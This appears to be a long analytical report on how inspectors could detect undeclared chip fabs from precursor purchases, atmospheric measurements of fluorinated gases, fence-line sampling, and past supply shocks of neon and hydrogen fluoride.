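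The premium for purer gas looks more promising as a sign of advanced chips. In June, 6N gas (99.9999 percent) cost 2,200 to 3,000 yuan per kilogram, 1.2 to 1.8 times the price of 5N. TrendForce associates 5N with logic at 14 to 28 nanometres and flash below 64 layers, and 6N with logic below 7 nanometres and flash above 200 layers. A growing premium might therefore reflect demand for newer chips, but it wouldn't distinguish processors from flash. Losing the output of the Japanese producers, which specialise in 6N and above, would also raise the premium, even if nobody built another fab. Not every supplier divides the market this way. EMD Group's *WF6 ─ Tungsten Hexafluoride Megaclass* lists its purest grade, at 99.9995 percent, for logic, DRAM and flash alike.

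The 2026 price did not distinguish advanced logic from memory, and an undeclared fab would have had no visible effect on it. A 20,000-wafer logic fab uses 7 tonnes a year, about a thousandth of the world total. That amount would cost about $1.8 million at June's 5N price, or $7 per wafer.

### The most specific precursors are the easiest to hide

The same logic fab needs very little hafnium. If the surface to coat is three times the area of the wafer, because transistors are three-dimensional, the film on each wafer takes about 6 milligrams of hafnium tetrachloride. If 10 percent of the precursor becomes film, the fab buys 15 kilograms a year. At 1 percent it buys 150 kilograms, which one van could carry. Hafnium tetrachloride is a solid that should keep for years if it stays dry, so a government could buy a decade's supply before signing an agreement. It could also make its own from hafnium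 oxide in a pilot plant, though purifying the product for chips would take skill.

A ten-year stock of WF6 would be about 70 tonnes of toxic, corrosive liquefied gas. A state could store that much, but it would need hundreds of cylinders and a site equipped for leaks. Making WF6 is a larger job than storing it. Analysts cited by TrendForce estimate that building new capacity and qualifying it with customers takes 18 to 24 months. But buying the ingredients would not reveal the plant. A year's supply of seven tonnes contains only about 4.3 tonnes of tungsten, a metal that toolmakers buy in bulk. The other ingredient can be NF3, which Peric has used to make WF6 since 2007.

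WF6 may become a less useful indicator. Some flash makers have begun to replace tungsten with molybdenum, which would gradually remove the largest WF6 users from the market. The remaining purchases would then be a better indicator of logic and DRAM production, but those fabs could also switch to molybdenum and stop appearing in WF6 records.

Jackson points out that a fab can spend just $100,000 a year on a gas and still be unable to run without it. Quantity therefore matters less for stopping a fab than for estimating its output, and inspectors would have reason to investigate any new customer for a hafnium or zirconium precursor, however small the order. To find that customer, they would need the supplier's records, which a state with its own precursor makers, such as China, could withhold.

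## What measurements of the atmosphere can and cannot locate

Long-lived gases drift across borders, so a station in one country can measure the NF3, CF4, C2F6 and SF6 that factories in another have released, even if that country withholds its suppliers' records. Researchers use these measurements to make top-down estimates, which work backwards from the concentration of a gas in the air to the amount emitted. Inventories, which start from gas use or production, are bottom-up estimates. A top-down estimate doesn't depend on what a fab or its government reports, so it is attractive for checking an agreement. Its value to an inspector depends on how small a source it can detect and how precisely it can locate that source.

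### From air samples to emissions

*Inverse modelling of CF4 and NF3 emissions in East Asia* (Arnold, Manning and colleagues, 2018) uses measurements of air at Gosan, a station on a 72-metre cliff on the South Korean island of Jeju. The Korean mainland is about 100 kilometres away, Kyushu in Japan about 250 and Shanghai about 500, so the wind brings air from much of the region's chip industry. Gosan belongs to the Advanced Global Atmospheric Gases Experiment (AGAGE), an international network that tracks trace gases.

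An instrument called a Medusa takes in a sample of air about every two hours. It concentrates the trace gases in a cold trap, separates them, and identifies each one by the mass of its molecules and their fragments. Air worldwide contained about 86 parts per trillion of CF4 and 4.9 of C2F6 in 2020, according to *Substantial increase in perfluorocarbons CF4 (PFC-14) and C2F6 (PFC-116) emissions in China* (An, Prinn and colleagues, 2024). In 2018 only about 20 Medusas were running worldwide, and researchers had not demonstrated any other instrument that could measure NF3 in ordinary air.

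Most of the gas in each sample is old and well mixed through the hemisphere. Arnold and colleagues estimated this background from a station on the west coast of Ireland, which receives clean Atlantic air, and adjusted it for the direction from which air reached Gosan. The excess above the background comes from sources the air crossed recently.

To find out where the air had been, they ran a wind model backwards. For each hour, the UK Met Office's NAME model releases 5,000 imaginary particles at the station and follows them back through the previous 30 days of weather. A particle that came within 40 metres of the ground could have picked up gas there. Adding up these visits shows how much a given emission from each square of the map would raise the reading at Gosan. The result is a set of linear equations:

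*y* = *Hx* + residual

Here *y* is the list of readings, *x* is the list of unknown emissions, and *H* is the table of sensitivities from the wind model. The residual is the part of the readings that the model does not explain.

Suppose there are only two regions, A and B. On Monday the air crosses only A, and every 100 tonnes a year emitted there would add 0.2 parts per trillion to the reading. The reading is 0.6 above background, so A emits 300 tonnes a year. On Tuesday the air crosses both regions, and every 100 tonnes a year from either would add 0.1. The reading is 0.5 above background. A accounts for 0.3 of that and B for the other 0.2, so B emits 200 tonnes a year. If the air had crossed both regions every day as it did on Tuesday, the readings would have given only the total of 500 tonnes a year.

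Real readings are noisy, and there are far more regions. The computer therefore searches for the emissions, none of them negative, that minimise a score called the cost function:

*J* = (*Hx* − *y*)ᵀ *R*⁻¹ (*Hx* − *y*) + (*x* − *x*ₚ)ᵀ *B*⁻¹ (*x* − *x*ₚ)

The first term grows as the modelled readings, *Hx*, differ more from the real ones. *R* describes the uncertainty of the readings and the wind model, so a mismatch counts for less when the model is unreliable. The second term grows as the emissions differ more from a prior estimate, *x*ₚ, which usually comes from an inventory. *B* describes how uncertain that prior is.

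The choice of *B* matters a great deal for an undeclared fab, because no inventory lists the fab. Arnold and colleagues spread each country's inventory total evenly over its land and gave each square an uncertainty of 100 times its prior value, so the measurements largely determined the result. When the uncertainty was only ten times the prior value, the prior still noticeably influenced the estimates for China and South Korea.

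Other studies rely more on the prior. Püschel, Vojta and colleagues (2025), in *Global distribution of tetrafluoromethane (CF4) and hexafluoroethane (C2F6) emissions*, set the uncertainty at five times the prior, with a small minimum for squares where the inventory shows little or nothing. For CF4, that minimum is about 9 kilograms a year in a one-degree square at the latitude of central China. Placing a few hundred kilograms of CF4 in a square given that minimum would therefore raise the score steeply, and the calculation would tend to assign the gas to neighbouring squares with known sources. An and colleagues distributed their prior by night-time brightness, which gives a fab far from any city a low starting estimate.

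### How precisely a source can be placed

The squares in Arnold and colleagues' model measure about 0.35 degrees of longitude by 0.23 of latitude, or roughly 31 by 26 kilometres in South Korea. The model has more than 29,000 squares, too many for one station to tell apart, so the researchers merged them into about 100 larger areas. They then chose an area with high emissions that the station could detect well, split it in two, and repeated this 50 times. The smallest area they allowed was four squares, or about 3,300 square kilometres, more than five times the size of Seoul. They did not consider even the larger patterns on the map reliable in China, given its distance from the station.

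They also assumed that emissions stayed constant through each calendar year, because they had too few readings to estimate changes within a year. A fab that started up in October would therefore look like a source running all year at a quarter of its actual rate.

To check the method, they applied it to CHF3, whose emissions other teams had already studied closely. They estimated China's 2012 emissions at 10.7 ± 4.6 gigagrams (Gg; 1 Gg is 1,000 tonnes). A team using three stations and a more detailed prior had found 8.8 ± 0.8 Gg. The central figures were reasonably close, though the first had a very wide uncertainty range.

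The estimates for CF4 were less reliable. In most years, the estimate for China was between 4.0 and 4.7 Gg, but for 2012 it jumped to 8.25 ± 2.59 Gg. China would then have released 74 percent of the world's CF4, up from 37 to 45 percent in the preceding four years, yet the global concentration showed no matching rise. Arnold and colleagues concluded that the jump was very likely spurious. It probably arose because the calculation placed some emissions too far from Gosan. Gas from a distant source is more diluted when it arrives, so the source has to be larger to explain the same reading.

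An and colleagues later used stations inside China to estimate the country's emissions for the same year at 4.7 Gg (range 4.2 to 5.0). The increase of about 3,500 tonnes inferred from the single station was therefore false, and it could have been mistaken for evidence of new factories. Arnold and colleagues note that two stations on opposite sides of the area would give much better information about where emissions come from.

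### What the NF3 studies found

NF3 deserves the most attention because few industries use it. *Increases in Global and East Asian Nitrogen Trifluoride (NF3) Emissions* (Liu, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) combined measurements from eight AGAGE stations with a global model. *Nitrogen Trifluoride Emissions in China from 2017 to 2021* (Weng, An and colleagues, 2024) used measurements from nine stations in China. *Emissions of Perfluorinated Greenhouse Gases in Southeastern China* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) covered a smaller region with frequent readings from a station in Shenzhen.

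| Study | Area | Year | NF3 released (Gg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arnold and colleagues | South Korea | 2015 | 0.60 ± 0.07 |
| Liu and colleagues | South Korea | 2015 | 0.38 ± 0.07 |
| Liu and colleagues | South Korea | 2021 | 0.65 ± 0.10 |
| Liu and colleagues | China, including Taiwan | 2015 | 0.93 ± 0.15 |
| Liu and colleagues | China, including Taiwan | 2021 | 1.53 ± 0.20 |
| Weng and colleagues | China | 2017 | 0.95 (0.82–1.07) |
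| Weng and colleagues | China | 2021 | 1.41 (1.28–1.55) |
| Chen and colleagues | Southeastern China | 2023 | 0.94 (0.69–1.25) |
| Liu and colleagues | World | 2021 | 3.38 ± 0.61 |

The two estimates for China in 2021 agree well, considering that they come from different stations and models. But the estimates for South Korea in 2015 differ by more than half and their ranges don't overlap, even though Gosan is closer to South Korea than to any other country. The stated uncertainties therefore probably leave out some of the error from the choice of model.

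Changes from year to year are even harder to interpret. Weng and colleagues found that China's emissions rose by 0.65 Gg between 2017 and 2020, which implies about 1.60 Gg in 2020, more than in 2021. A chip shortage gave fabs a strong reason to run at full capacity in 2021, so chip output probably did not fall. Better abatement could have lowered emissions, or the difference could be noise.

The uncertainty in China's total is about 140 to 200 tonnes, at least 2,000 times the 71 kilograms a year that reached the air from the example fab with abatement, so we cannot detect one such fab from a national total. We could detect the growth of a whole industry, and Chen and colleagues may have done so. They found that NF3 emissions in southeastern China grew by 40 percent a year from 2021 to 2023, nearly doubling. They attribute this to expanding chip production, but Shenzhen also has some of the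 world's largest display factories.

These figures also arrive late. Weng et al. and Liu et al. published estimates for 2021 in 2024. Chen et al. were quicker, publishing results for 2023 in March 2025, but by then a fab that opened at the start of 2023 would have been running for more than two years.

### Hotspots without fabs

Weng and colleagues found high NF3 emissions around the Pearl and Yangtze river deltas and in Hubei, all of which have established chip industries. They also found high emissions further north, in Hebei, Henan and Shandong, which are less known for chips.

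The plants that make NF3 are a plausible explanation. MarketPublishers' *Global Nitrogen Trifluoride (NF3) (MCP-1381) Competitive Landscape Professional Research Report 2025* (2025) lists three Chinese companies among the main producers, one in each of the three northern provinces: Peric in Handan, Hebei; the Liming Research Institute of Chemical Industry in Luoyang, Henan; and Shandong Feiyuan in Shandong. These company addresses don't prove that the gas came from their plants, since solar and display factories in the region could also have released it. But Arnold and colleagues also found a hotspot on South Korea's southeast coast, near a known NF3 plant at Ulsan, and concluded that making the gas, as well as using it, could be a significant source.

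A leak at a plant that makes NF3 could easily hide a fab's emissions. A plant that makes 10,000 tonnes a year and loses 1 percent releases 100 tonnes, about 1,400 times as much as the example fab. An inspector who went to the centre of an NF3 hotspot might therefore find the fab's supplier instead of the fab. The supplier's delivery records would still be useful, but inspectors could already find the supplier in market reports.

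### Telling a fab from an aluminium smelter

CF4 and C2F6 come mainly from two industries, electronics and aluminium smelting. A smelter passes a current through a bath of molten fluoride salts and dissolved alumina. If the alumina runs low, the voltage jumps and the carbon electrode reacts with fluorine from the salts, which forms both gases. Researchers can try to tell the two industries' emissions apart by the ratio of C2F6 to CF4.

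Kim, Fraser and colleagues (2014), in *Quantifying aluminum and semiconductor industry perfluorocarbon emissions from atmospheric measurements*, worked out the ratio of C2F6 to CF4 by mass in places where only one of the two industries was important. The ratio was 0.10 in air from two smelters in southern Australia, which had no chip factories. In air from South Korea, Taiwan and Japan, which had very little smelting, it was 0.35, 0.34 and 0.51. The average for these three, weighted by chip capacity, was 0.40 ± 0.19. An and colleagues use a rule of thumb of less than 0.1 for aluminium and more than 0.4 for chips and displays, although South Korea and Taiwan fell below 0.4.

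In eastern China, An and colleagues found an average ratio of 0.28. If *s* is the share of CF4 that comes from electronics, then

0.28 = 0.40*s* + 0.10(1 − *s*)

and *s* is 0.6. Electronics would account for 60 percent of the region's CF4 and 86 percent of its C2F6. With Taiwan's ratio in place of the average, the electronics share of CF4 rises to 75 percent, and with Japan's it falls to 44 percent. An and colleagues describe the two industries' contributions as comparable, which is about as much as the ratio can support. In northwestern China, where the ratio was close to 0.1, the emissions followed the map of aluminium production. Some of the highest C2F6 emissions, by contrast, came from around the Yangtze delta, where there are many chip and display factories.

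The method assumes that fabs still release the two gases in the proportions of the late 2000s, but many have since replaced C2F6 with NF3 for cleaning. Püschel and colleagues found that South Korea's ratio of C2F6 to CF4 fell from 0.41 in 2006–2011 to 0.05 in 2018–2023. By the rule of thumb, all the country's CF4 would now come from smelting, but it has no active aluminium smelters. Japan's ratio fell from 0.83 to 0.59 and Taiwan's from 0.36 to 0.23. South Korea's latest figure is less certain than the others because the study's Gosan readings end in December 2019, according to its supplement, but all three ratios fell. The chemistry also supports a falling ratio, because a fab that stops buying C2F6 still releases CF4 as a by-product.

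A high ratio is therefore still decent evidence of electronics manufacturing, but a low one no longer rules out a modern fab. If a state built a fab in a province with smelters, its CF4 would be indistinguishable from theirs. In northwestern China alone, annual CF4 emissions rose by 1.8 Gg between 2012 and 2019–2021.

SF6 has a similar problem because the power industry also emits it. An, Prinn and colleagues (2024), in *Sustained growth of sulfur hexafluoride emissions in China inferred from atmospheric observations*, found that China's emissions roughly doubled from 2.6 Gg in 2011 to 5.1 Gg in 2021. Emissions by province closely followed electricity generation and use, with a correlation of 0.83. An earlier inventory had ranked chipmaking fourth among China's SF6 sources, behind power, medical uses and magnesium production.

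Most of the etching gas c-C4F8 emitted in southeastern China in winter must come from sources other than fabs, although the gas looks more specific to chips. *Inverse Modeling of High Global Warming Potential Perfluorinated Greenhouse Gases* (2025), by Chen and colleagues, reports that emissions there were about five times higher in winter than in spring and autumn, whereas fabs run day and night all year. The researchers suspect that the gas comes from chemical plants that use the refrigerant HCFC-22 as a raw material.

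### How much the inventories miss

An inspector cannot reliably find an undeclared fab by subtracting a country's declared emissions from the measured total, because the two figures are usually far apart even when nobody is hiding anything.

| Gas and area | Inventory | Share of the top-down estimate it accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| CF4, China | Official reports to the UN | 34–41% |
| C2F6, China | Official reports to the UN | 23–28% |
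| CF4, China | EDGAR | 24–36% |
| C2F6, China | EDGAR | 14–20% |
| NF3, world, 2020 | EPA | 15% |

The figures for China come from An and colleagues. EDGAR is a global emissions database compiled by the European Commission. The NF3 share comes from two totals in Guo and Fang's *Revealing the global emission gaps for fully fluorinated greenhouse gases* (2024), which gives 9.9 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in the EPA's global inventory and 68 million tonnes from measurements. Guo and Fang also found no NF3 figures in the UN's records from developing countries, which here include China and South Korea, so there is no official figure to compare with the measured NF3 total for either country.

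Much of the gap seems to come from poor accounting. Kim and colleagues estimated that the chip industry's real CF4 emissions between 1990 and 2010 were about 3.6 times its reported ones, with a range from 1.4 to 25. They suspected that fabs destroyed less than the 90 percent of their exhaust that inventories assumed. A later study, *Emissions of Tetrafluoromethane (CF4) and Hexafluoroethane (C2F6) From East Asia* (2021), raised the same suspicion about Japan and South Korea. Either country's reported emissions could therefore be too low even if it had no hidden fabs.

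Püschel and colleagues found that measured and reported emissions agreed well for the United States, and better than for any other large emitter. Detailed reporting by each factory probably helps. A country that reported this carefully would be easier to check, but a gap of even a few percent in a national total would be much larger than one fab's emissions.

The size of the gap at any one time is therefore weak evidence. A sudden change in the gap would be more informative, provided that the country had not changed its emission factors, abatement or aluminium output in the same period. An and colleagues' figures imply that official reports missed about 3 Gg of China's CF4 emissions in 2012, and a new chip industry would have to be enormous to be noticeable against a gap of that size.

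### Whether emissions follow chip output

If fabs everywhere released a similar amount per wafer, a country's share of NF3 emissions would roughly match its share of the world's wafer capacity. South Korea appears to fit, with about 20 percent of capacity and, in Liu and colleagues' figures, 20 percent of NF3 emissions in 2015 and 19 percent in 2021. However, Arnold and colleagues put its share of emissions at about 20 percent in 2014 and 28 percent in 2015. Their figures imply that its emissions rose by about half in one year, much faster than a country can add fabs. South Korea also had a large display industry and at least one NF3 plant, so the match in Liu and colleagues' figures may be partly luck.

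China's NF3 emissions are far out of proportion to its wafer capacity. Weng and colleagues' estimate of its emissions in 2021 is 42 percent of Liu and colleagues' world total, while China had only around 15 percent of wafer capacity at the time. Display and solar factories, leaks from NF3 plants and weaker abatement could all contribute to the difference. An estimate of China's chip output based on its NF3 emissions, using South Korea as the standard, would have been almost three times the actual figure.

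Arnold and colleagues' results suggest that Taiwan released less NF3 than South Korea, despite having a chip industry of very similar size. They treat this result as highly uncertain because Gosan receives little air from Taiwan. Later studies give it slight support. Liu and colleagues count Taiwan with China. If Weng and colleagues leave Taiwan out, as An and colleagues do for CF4, subtracting their 2021 total from Liu and colleagues' total leaves 0.12 Gg for Taiwan, compared with 0.65 Gg for South Korea. But the uncertainty in the Taiwan estimate is about twice the estimate itself.

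Japan provides the clearest case of emissions changing without a matching change in chip output. Its national inventory shows NF3 emissions falling by 63 percent between 2013 and 2015, and Arnold and colleagues saw a decrease at Gosan consistent with the later part of that fall. Japanese fabs did not shut down on anything like that scale, so NF3 emissions would have been a misleading measure of their output. Japan is home to several NF3 producers, including Kanto Denka and Central Glass, so the most likely cause is that producers reduced leaks from their plants, and fabs perhaps improved their abatement as well.

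### CFC-11 and other treaty violations

Atmospheric measurements have exposed a breach of an international agreement before. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, required countries to end production of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, by 2010. Montzka and colleagues reported in 2018 that global emissions were about 13 Gg a year higher after 2012. The following year, Rigby, Park and colleagues used readings from Gosan and the Japanese island of Hateruma to trace much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions there were 7.0 ± 3.0 Gg a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, and the increase came mainly from around Shandong and Hebei. Journalists and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had found Chinese foam factories that used the gas. By 2019, emissions from the region had returned to their earlier level.

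The CFC-11 case is an encouraging precedent, but an undeclared fab would be much harder to locate. The extra CFC-11 was nearly five times all the NF3 that China released in 2021, and about 100,000 times what the example fab releases. Any new production of CFC-11 was also illegal, so the rise itself was evidence of a violation, whereas declared fabs release NF3 lawfully every day. Even with these advantages, the station measurements narrowed the source only to a couple of provinces, about seven years after the increase began, and people on the ground had to find the factories.

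More recent cases are similar in scale. CHF3 (HFC-23) falls under the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol. *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* estimates from Gosan readings that eastern China released 5.6 ± 0.7 Gg in 2023, down from 8.0 ± 1.0 Gg in 2018. Inside Climate News' *A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels* reports that this suggests China may be violating the agreement. Measurements can also support a country's claim to have complied. *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 6,814 new measurements to show that China had phased out the banned gas CFC-12.

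With more stations, researchers can find smaller sources. *Characterization of German SF6 Emissions* traced about a third of Germany's SF6 emissions to one region, where companies produce and recycle the gas. Germany emitted 89 ± 15 tonnes in 2023, so this region emitted roughly 30 tonnes. That is far less than the thousands of tonnes in the CFC-11 case, but still about 400 times the example fab's NF3 emissions.

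A dense network needs the cooperation of the country it covers. China's nine stations belong to its meteorological administration, and Püschel and colleagues had no readings from them after 2021. A state that wanted to hide a fab could stop publishing such data or stop collecting it. Leaving out the two northwestern stations changed An and colleagues' national totals by only about 10 percent, but it made the sources in the west harder to locate. Without Chinese data, foreign stations would still detect emissions from the east of the country fairly well. Their funding isn't secure, though, and Inside Climate News reports that the United States might cut its support for the global network.

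### Sampling at the fence

Exhaust from a suspected fab is far easier to detect just outside the building, because it has had little time to spread. Suppose the building releases one tonne of NF3 a year into a wind of 3 metres a second.

| | 1 kilometre downwind | 500 kilometres downwind |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the plume (assumed) | 200 metres | 100 kilometres |
| Height of the plume (assumed) | 50 metres | 1 kilometre |
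| NF3 added to the air | 350 parts per trillion | 0.035 parts per trillion |
| Compared with a background of about 3 parts per trillion | More than 100 times | About 1% |

The distant signal would be hard to separate from measurement error and other sources upwind, but the nearby one would be unmistakable. The example fab, which releases a fourteenth as much, would still add about 25 parts per trillion at one kilometre. Even if its abatement destroyed 99 percent of the NF3 leaving its tools, the remainder would add about 1.5 parts per trillion, or about half the background level. Abatement that made a fab undetectable at every station in Asia might therefore still leave it detectable from nearby.

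Sampling is simple. At most of the Chinese stations, staff fill a metal or glass flask with air weekly or daily and send it to a laboratory in Beijing, so the Medusa can stay there. An inspector could do the same on a public road downwind of a suspected fab, and fill another flask upwind to measure the background. Several flasks filled on different days would be better than one, because the wind may shift and the plume from a roof stack can pass over a person standing close to the wall.

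The mix of gases would help identify the building. NF3 alone could come from a solar factory or a gas depot. NF3 together with CF4, CHF3, SF6 and c-C4F8 would point to plasma etching, though a display factory might release several of the same gases. Inspectors could collect the same samples outside declared fabs to learn what mix to expect. Evidence from smelters suggests that gas ratios also remain useful for comparison over long distances. Kim and colleagues found a C2F6 to CF4 ratio of 0.10 at stations far from two Australian smelters, close to the 0.11 previously measured inside the exhaust stack of a third.

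Fence-line sampling would be much more reliable for showing that a building etches wafers than for estimating its output. To estimate output, the inspector would have to multiply the concentration by the wind speed and the size of the plume, which could easily introduce an error of a factor of two, and would also need to know how much of the exhaust the fab destroys. Sampling also requires someone to have already found the building, from satellite images, purchase records or a tip, and to be able to get within a few kilometres of it.

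## What supply shocks showed: neon in 2014 and 2022, hydrogen fluoride in 2019, helium in 2026

Purchase records could lead an inspector to a building worth sampling, but only if gas flows follow chip output. Supply shocks are a good test because a war or an export ban removes gas for reasons unrelated to chip demand, and an observer can then see how wafer output responds. If fabs need a fixed amount of gas per wafer and store little of it, output should fall soon after supply does. If output holds up, fabs are drawing on stocks, saving gas or buying from other suppliers, any of which could also mislead someone who estimates output from purchases.

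### How Ukraine came to purify half the world's neon

Neon makes up 0.0018 percent of air. In an air separation unit, it stays gaseous when the oxygen and nitrogen condense, and collects with helium. This crude mixture is typically about half neon, according to *Rare Gases (Krypton, Neon, Xenon)*, a 2022 briefing by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Capturing neon is profitable only at units that make more than 1,000 tonnes of oxygen a day. Most units that large serve steelworks, which blow oxygen through molten iron.

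A unit of that size takes in about 3.3 million cubic metres of air a day, containing 60 cubic metres of neon. Even if it recovered all of that neon, it would yield only 22,000 cubic metres a year. JRC gives the same capacity for South Korea's first neon plant, which was due to open in 2022.

The Soviet Union fitted the oxygen units at its steel mills with equipment to capture neon, krypton and xenon. After the country broke up, Russian mills kept producing crude neon, and Ukrainian companies refined it to more than 99.999 percent purity for lasers. Ingas, in Mariupol, bought crude gas from Russia and was close to two Ukrainian steelworks that also made it. Cryoin and Iceblick operated in Odesa. Iceblick was a large purifier in 2014 but seems to have left the neon business by 2022.

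Neon supply can therefore fail at the steelworks or at the purifier. Fewer than 20 plants worldwide purified neon before the 2022 invasion. JRC relays a report that, after the Ukrainian plants closed, Russia released crude neon into the air because it had nowhere to store it. Someone who counted only crude production would have missed much of the shortage.

### The price spike of 2014

Ukraine supplied about 70 percent of chipmakers' neon when Russia seized Crimea in 2014. Its purifiers kept working, but shipments ran late and had trouble crossing the Russian border. Sources differ on how much the price rose. DeCarlo and Goodman cite reports of a rise of more than 600 percent. JRC reports that the price rose sixfold in almost a single day, and that the annual price was about 20 times higher in 2015 than in 2013. SPIE reports a rise of 60 percent, which looks like a typo for 600.

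Ukraine's export statistics show a smaller and later increase. Its rare-gas exports averaged $52 per cubic metre in 2013, $51 in 2014 and $174 in 2015. Suppliers sell most neon under confidential long-term contracts, so a jump in the spot price could easily take a year to affect the average.

The average is also a poor measure of neon's price because the customs code covers krypton and xenon as well. Xenon sold for about €11,000 per cubic metre in Germany in 2018. If its share of a shipment rose by one percentage point, the average would rise by about €110 per cubic metre, more than the 2013 value, even if neon's price stayed the same.

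Chip production did not fall with the neon supply. Shipments of silicon wafers to chipmakers grew by about 11 percent in 2014 and 3 percent in 2015, according to SEMI. Weaker demand for electronics would explain the slower growth in 2015 at least as well as a gas shortage would. The lasting effect was on gas use, because the shortage led Cymer and Gigaphoton to rewrite their lasers' software.

### The halt in 2022

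Cryoin stopped production on 24 February 2022, the day of the invasion, and could not fill March orders for 13,000 cubic metres. Ingas also shut down as Russian forces besieged Mariupol. The two companies supplied 45 to 54 percent of the world's semiconductor-grade neon, according to a Reuters calculation published in the Cyprus Mail. Reuters based this range on the companies' own figures and Techcet's figure of 540 tonnes (about 600,000 cubic metres) for chipmakers' annual use.

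Ingas produced 15,000 to 20,000 cubic metres of neon a month and sold about 75 percent of it to the chip industry. Cryoin produced roughly 10,000 to 15,000 cubic metres a month.

| What the calculation includes | Cubic metres a year | Share of chipmakers' use |
|---|---|---|
| Ingas's sales to chipmakers and all of Cryoin's output | 255,000–360,000 | 43–60% |
| Everything both companies made | 300,000–420,000 | 50–70% |
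| Reuters' published share, converted back | 270,000–324,000 | 45–54% |

The published range falls within the wider range in the first row. Reuters may have had more exact figures, or may not have assumed that both companies were at their lowest or highest output at once. The estimate also depends on temperature, because a cubic metre of neon weighs 0.90 kilograms at 0°C but 0.84 at 20°C. Using the lighter figure changes the first row to 40 to 56 percent. "About half" is a fair summary, but the figures are not precise enough to support a second decimal place.

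Even in peacetime, customs records did not match the output reported by the world's two most important neon suppliers. DeCarlo and Goodman's chart shows Ukraine's rare-gas exports staying below $50 million a year. At the 2021 average of $228 per cubic metre, that is at most about 220,000 cubic metres, at least a quarter less than the two companies said they produced. The companies may have quoted capacity instead of sales, sold some gas within Ukraine, or exported some as laser mixtures under another customs code.

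### A price that rose before the war

| Date | What was sold | Price per cubic metre |
|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | Neon in China, 99.9% pure | 400 yuan (about $62) |
| Late February 2022 | Same | Over 1,600 yuan (about $250) |
| March 2022 | Same market | Roughly 4,000–16,000 yuan ($630–2,500) |
| 2023 | South Korea's neon imports, average | About $150–160 |

The March figure is a range because JRC reports a tenfold rise but not the starting price. The lower end is ten times the October price, and the upper end is ten times the price just before the invasion.

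The price of neon in China had quadrupled by the time Russia invaded Ukraine. DeCarlo and Goodman attribute much of the increase to the Chinese government closing steel mills to clean the air for the Winter Olympics and to reduce demand for Australian iron ore. Crude neon is a byproduct of making oxygen for steel, so the closures reduced its supply. An analyst who saw only the price that winter might reasonably have guessed that China was opening fabs.

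Wafer shipments show no sign that the shortage cut production. JRC, citing SEMI, reports that they reached a record in the first quarter of 2022, 10 percent higher than a year earlier. They rose by about 4 percent over the whole year, and the large chipmakers announced no major cuts for lack of neon. Shipments fell by about 14 percent in 2023, when the neon shortage was easing, because electronics companies had bought more chips than they could use. Chipmakers can stockpile blank wafers, so shipments don't exactly equal wafer starts, but stockpiling alone is unlikely to hide the loss of nearly half the industry's output.

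### How fabs got through 2022

Stocks last longer in a partial shortage than their size suggests. If a chipmaker holds enough gas for *S* months of normal use, loses a fraction *f* of its deliveries and cuts its use by a fraction *s*, the stock lasts

*T* = *S* ÷ (*f* − *s*)

A fab with two months' stock that lost half its deliveries could run for four months, or for eight if it also cut its use by a quarter. If it cut its use by half, the remaining deliveries would be enough without drawing on the stock.

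Estimates of neon stocks ranged from one month's supply to twelve. Lita Shon-Roy, Techcet's president, thought that the largest chipmakers had two months or more and that many smaller ones had much less. Fabs that had not yet adopted the newer laser software could cut their neon use by 25 percent. Some buyers had also shifted their purchases away from Ukraine after 2014. ASML, for example, reportedly got only 20 percent of its neon from Russia and Ukraine.

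New supply was slower to arrive. Estimates of the time needed to start production elsewhere ranged from 9 months to 3 years, and a chipmaker then needs 3 to 18 months to qualify a new source. Linde's $250 million plant in Texas, a response to the 2014 shock, was designed to make 40 million litres a year, about 7 percent of what chipmakers used in 2021. TSMC planned to bring some production to Taiwan, and China had already added a lot of capacity. SPIE's mention of a "neon-rich area" off Brazil appears to be a mistake, because Neon is the name of an oil discovery there.

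Price hardly affected the decision to keep producing. Even at $2,500 per cubic metre, the neon for the DUV-only 7 nanometre wafer in the earlier example costs less than $20, and the finished wafer sells for thousands of dollars.

### Neon since the peak

JRC judged in 2022 that Ukraine's plants were unlikely to reopen soon. Russia captured Mariupol, where Ingas had its plant, in May of that year. Ukraine kept control of Odesa, so Cryoin's plant there had a better chance of restarting. It's hard to tell from public information how much neon Ukraine made in 2025 and 2026. Current prices are also uncertain, because most sales are under private contracts.

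South Korea has the most useful data on the market after the peak because, unlike other large importers, it records neon separately from krypton and xenon. JRC's figures imply that the country needed about 137,500 cubic metres a year. The new domestic plant could supply 22,000 of that, leaving 115,500 to import. KED Global's figure for 2023 imports converts to about 114,000 cubic metres if its unit is kilograms. The close match supports reading the unit as kilograms and suggests that Korean neon use had changed little, though both figures are rough.

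Neon is probably no longer scarce. *The AI economy runs on helium* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarises an analysis in which the credit rating agency Moody's treats the neon shock as a past event that led fabs to invest in recycling. A physicist quoted in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) suggests that neon might cost 10,000 times as much as helium, but this is far too high. At South Korea's 2023 import price, neon would cost roughly four to eight times as much as helium did in October 2026.

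### Hydrogen fluoride in 2019

Fabs use hydrogen fluoride (HF) as an acid to clean wafers and as a gas to etch oxide. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan began requiring a separate licence for every shipment of HF and two other chip materials to South Korea. Exporters could previously use a general licence covering several years of sales. A licence review could take about 90 days, but fabs can store HF for only about a month.

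Japan's trade statistics show that HF exports to South Korea fell by more than four-fifths between June and July 2019 and to zero in August. Japan then exported only very small amounts until the Japanese government approved larger shipments towards the end of the year. According to South Korean data, HF imports from Japan fell from about $67 million in 2018 to $36 million in 2019 and $9 million in 2020.

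Samsung and SK hynix closed no fabs for lack of HF, and the official index of Korean chip production was higher in late 2019 than a year earlier. Chipmakers drew on stocks and imported acid from countries other than Japan. Soulbrain, a Korean chemical company, expanded its purification of HF, and SK Materials developed its own supply of HF gas. Anyone estimating output from Japanese deliveries would have wrongly concluded that South Korea's fabs had shut in August.

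The total from all countries would have been a better but still flawed guide. The usual customs code for HF does not separate cheap industrial acid from the pure grades that fabs use. If a company stops importing purified acid from Japan and refines crude acid from China, the value of imports falls even though fabs use as much as before.

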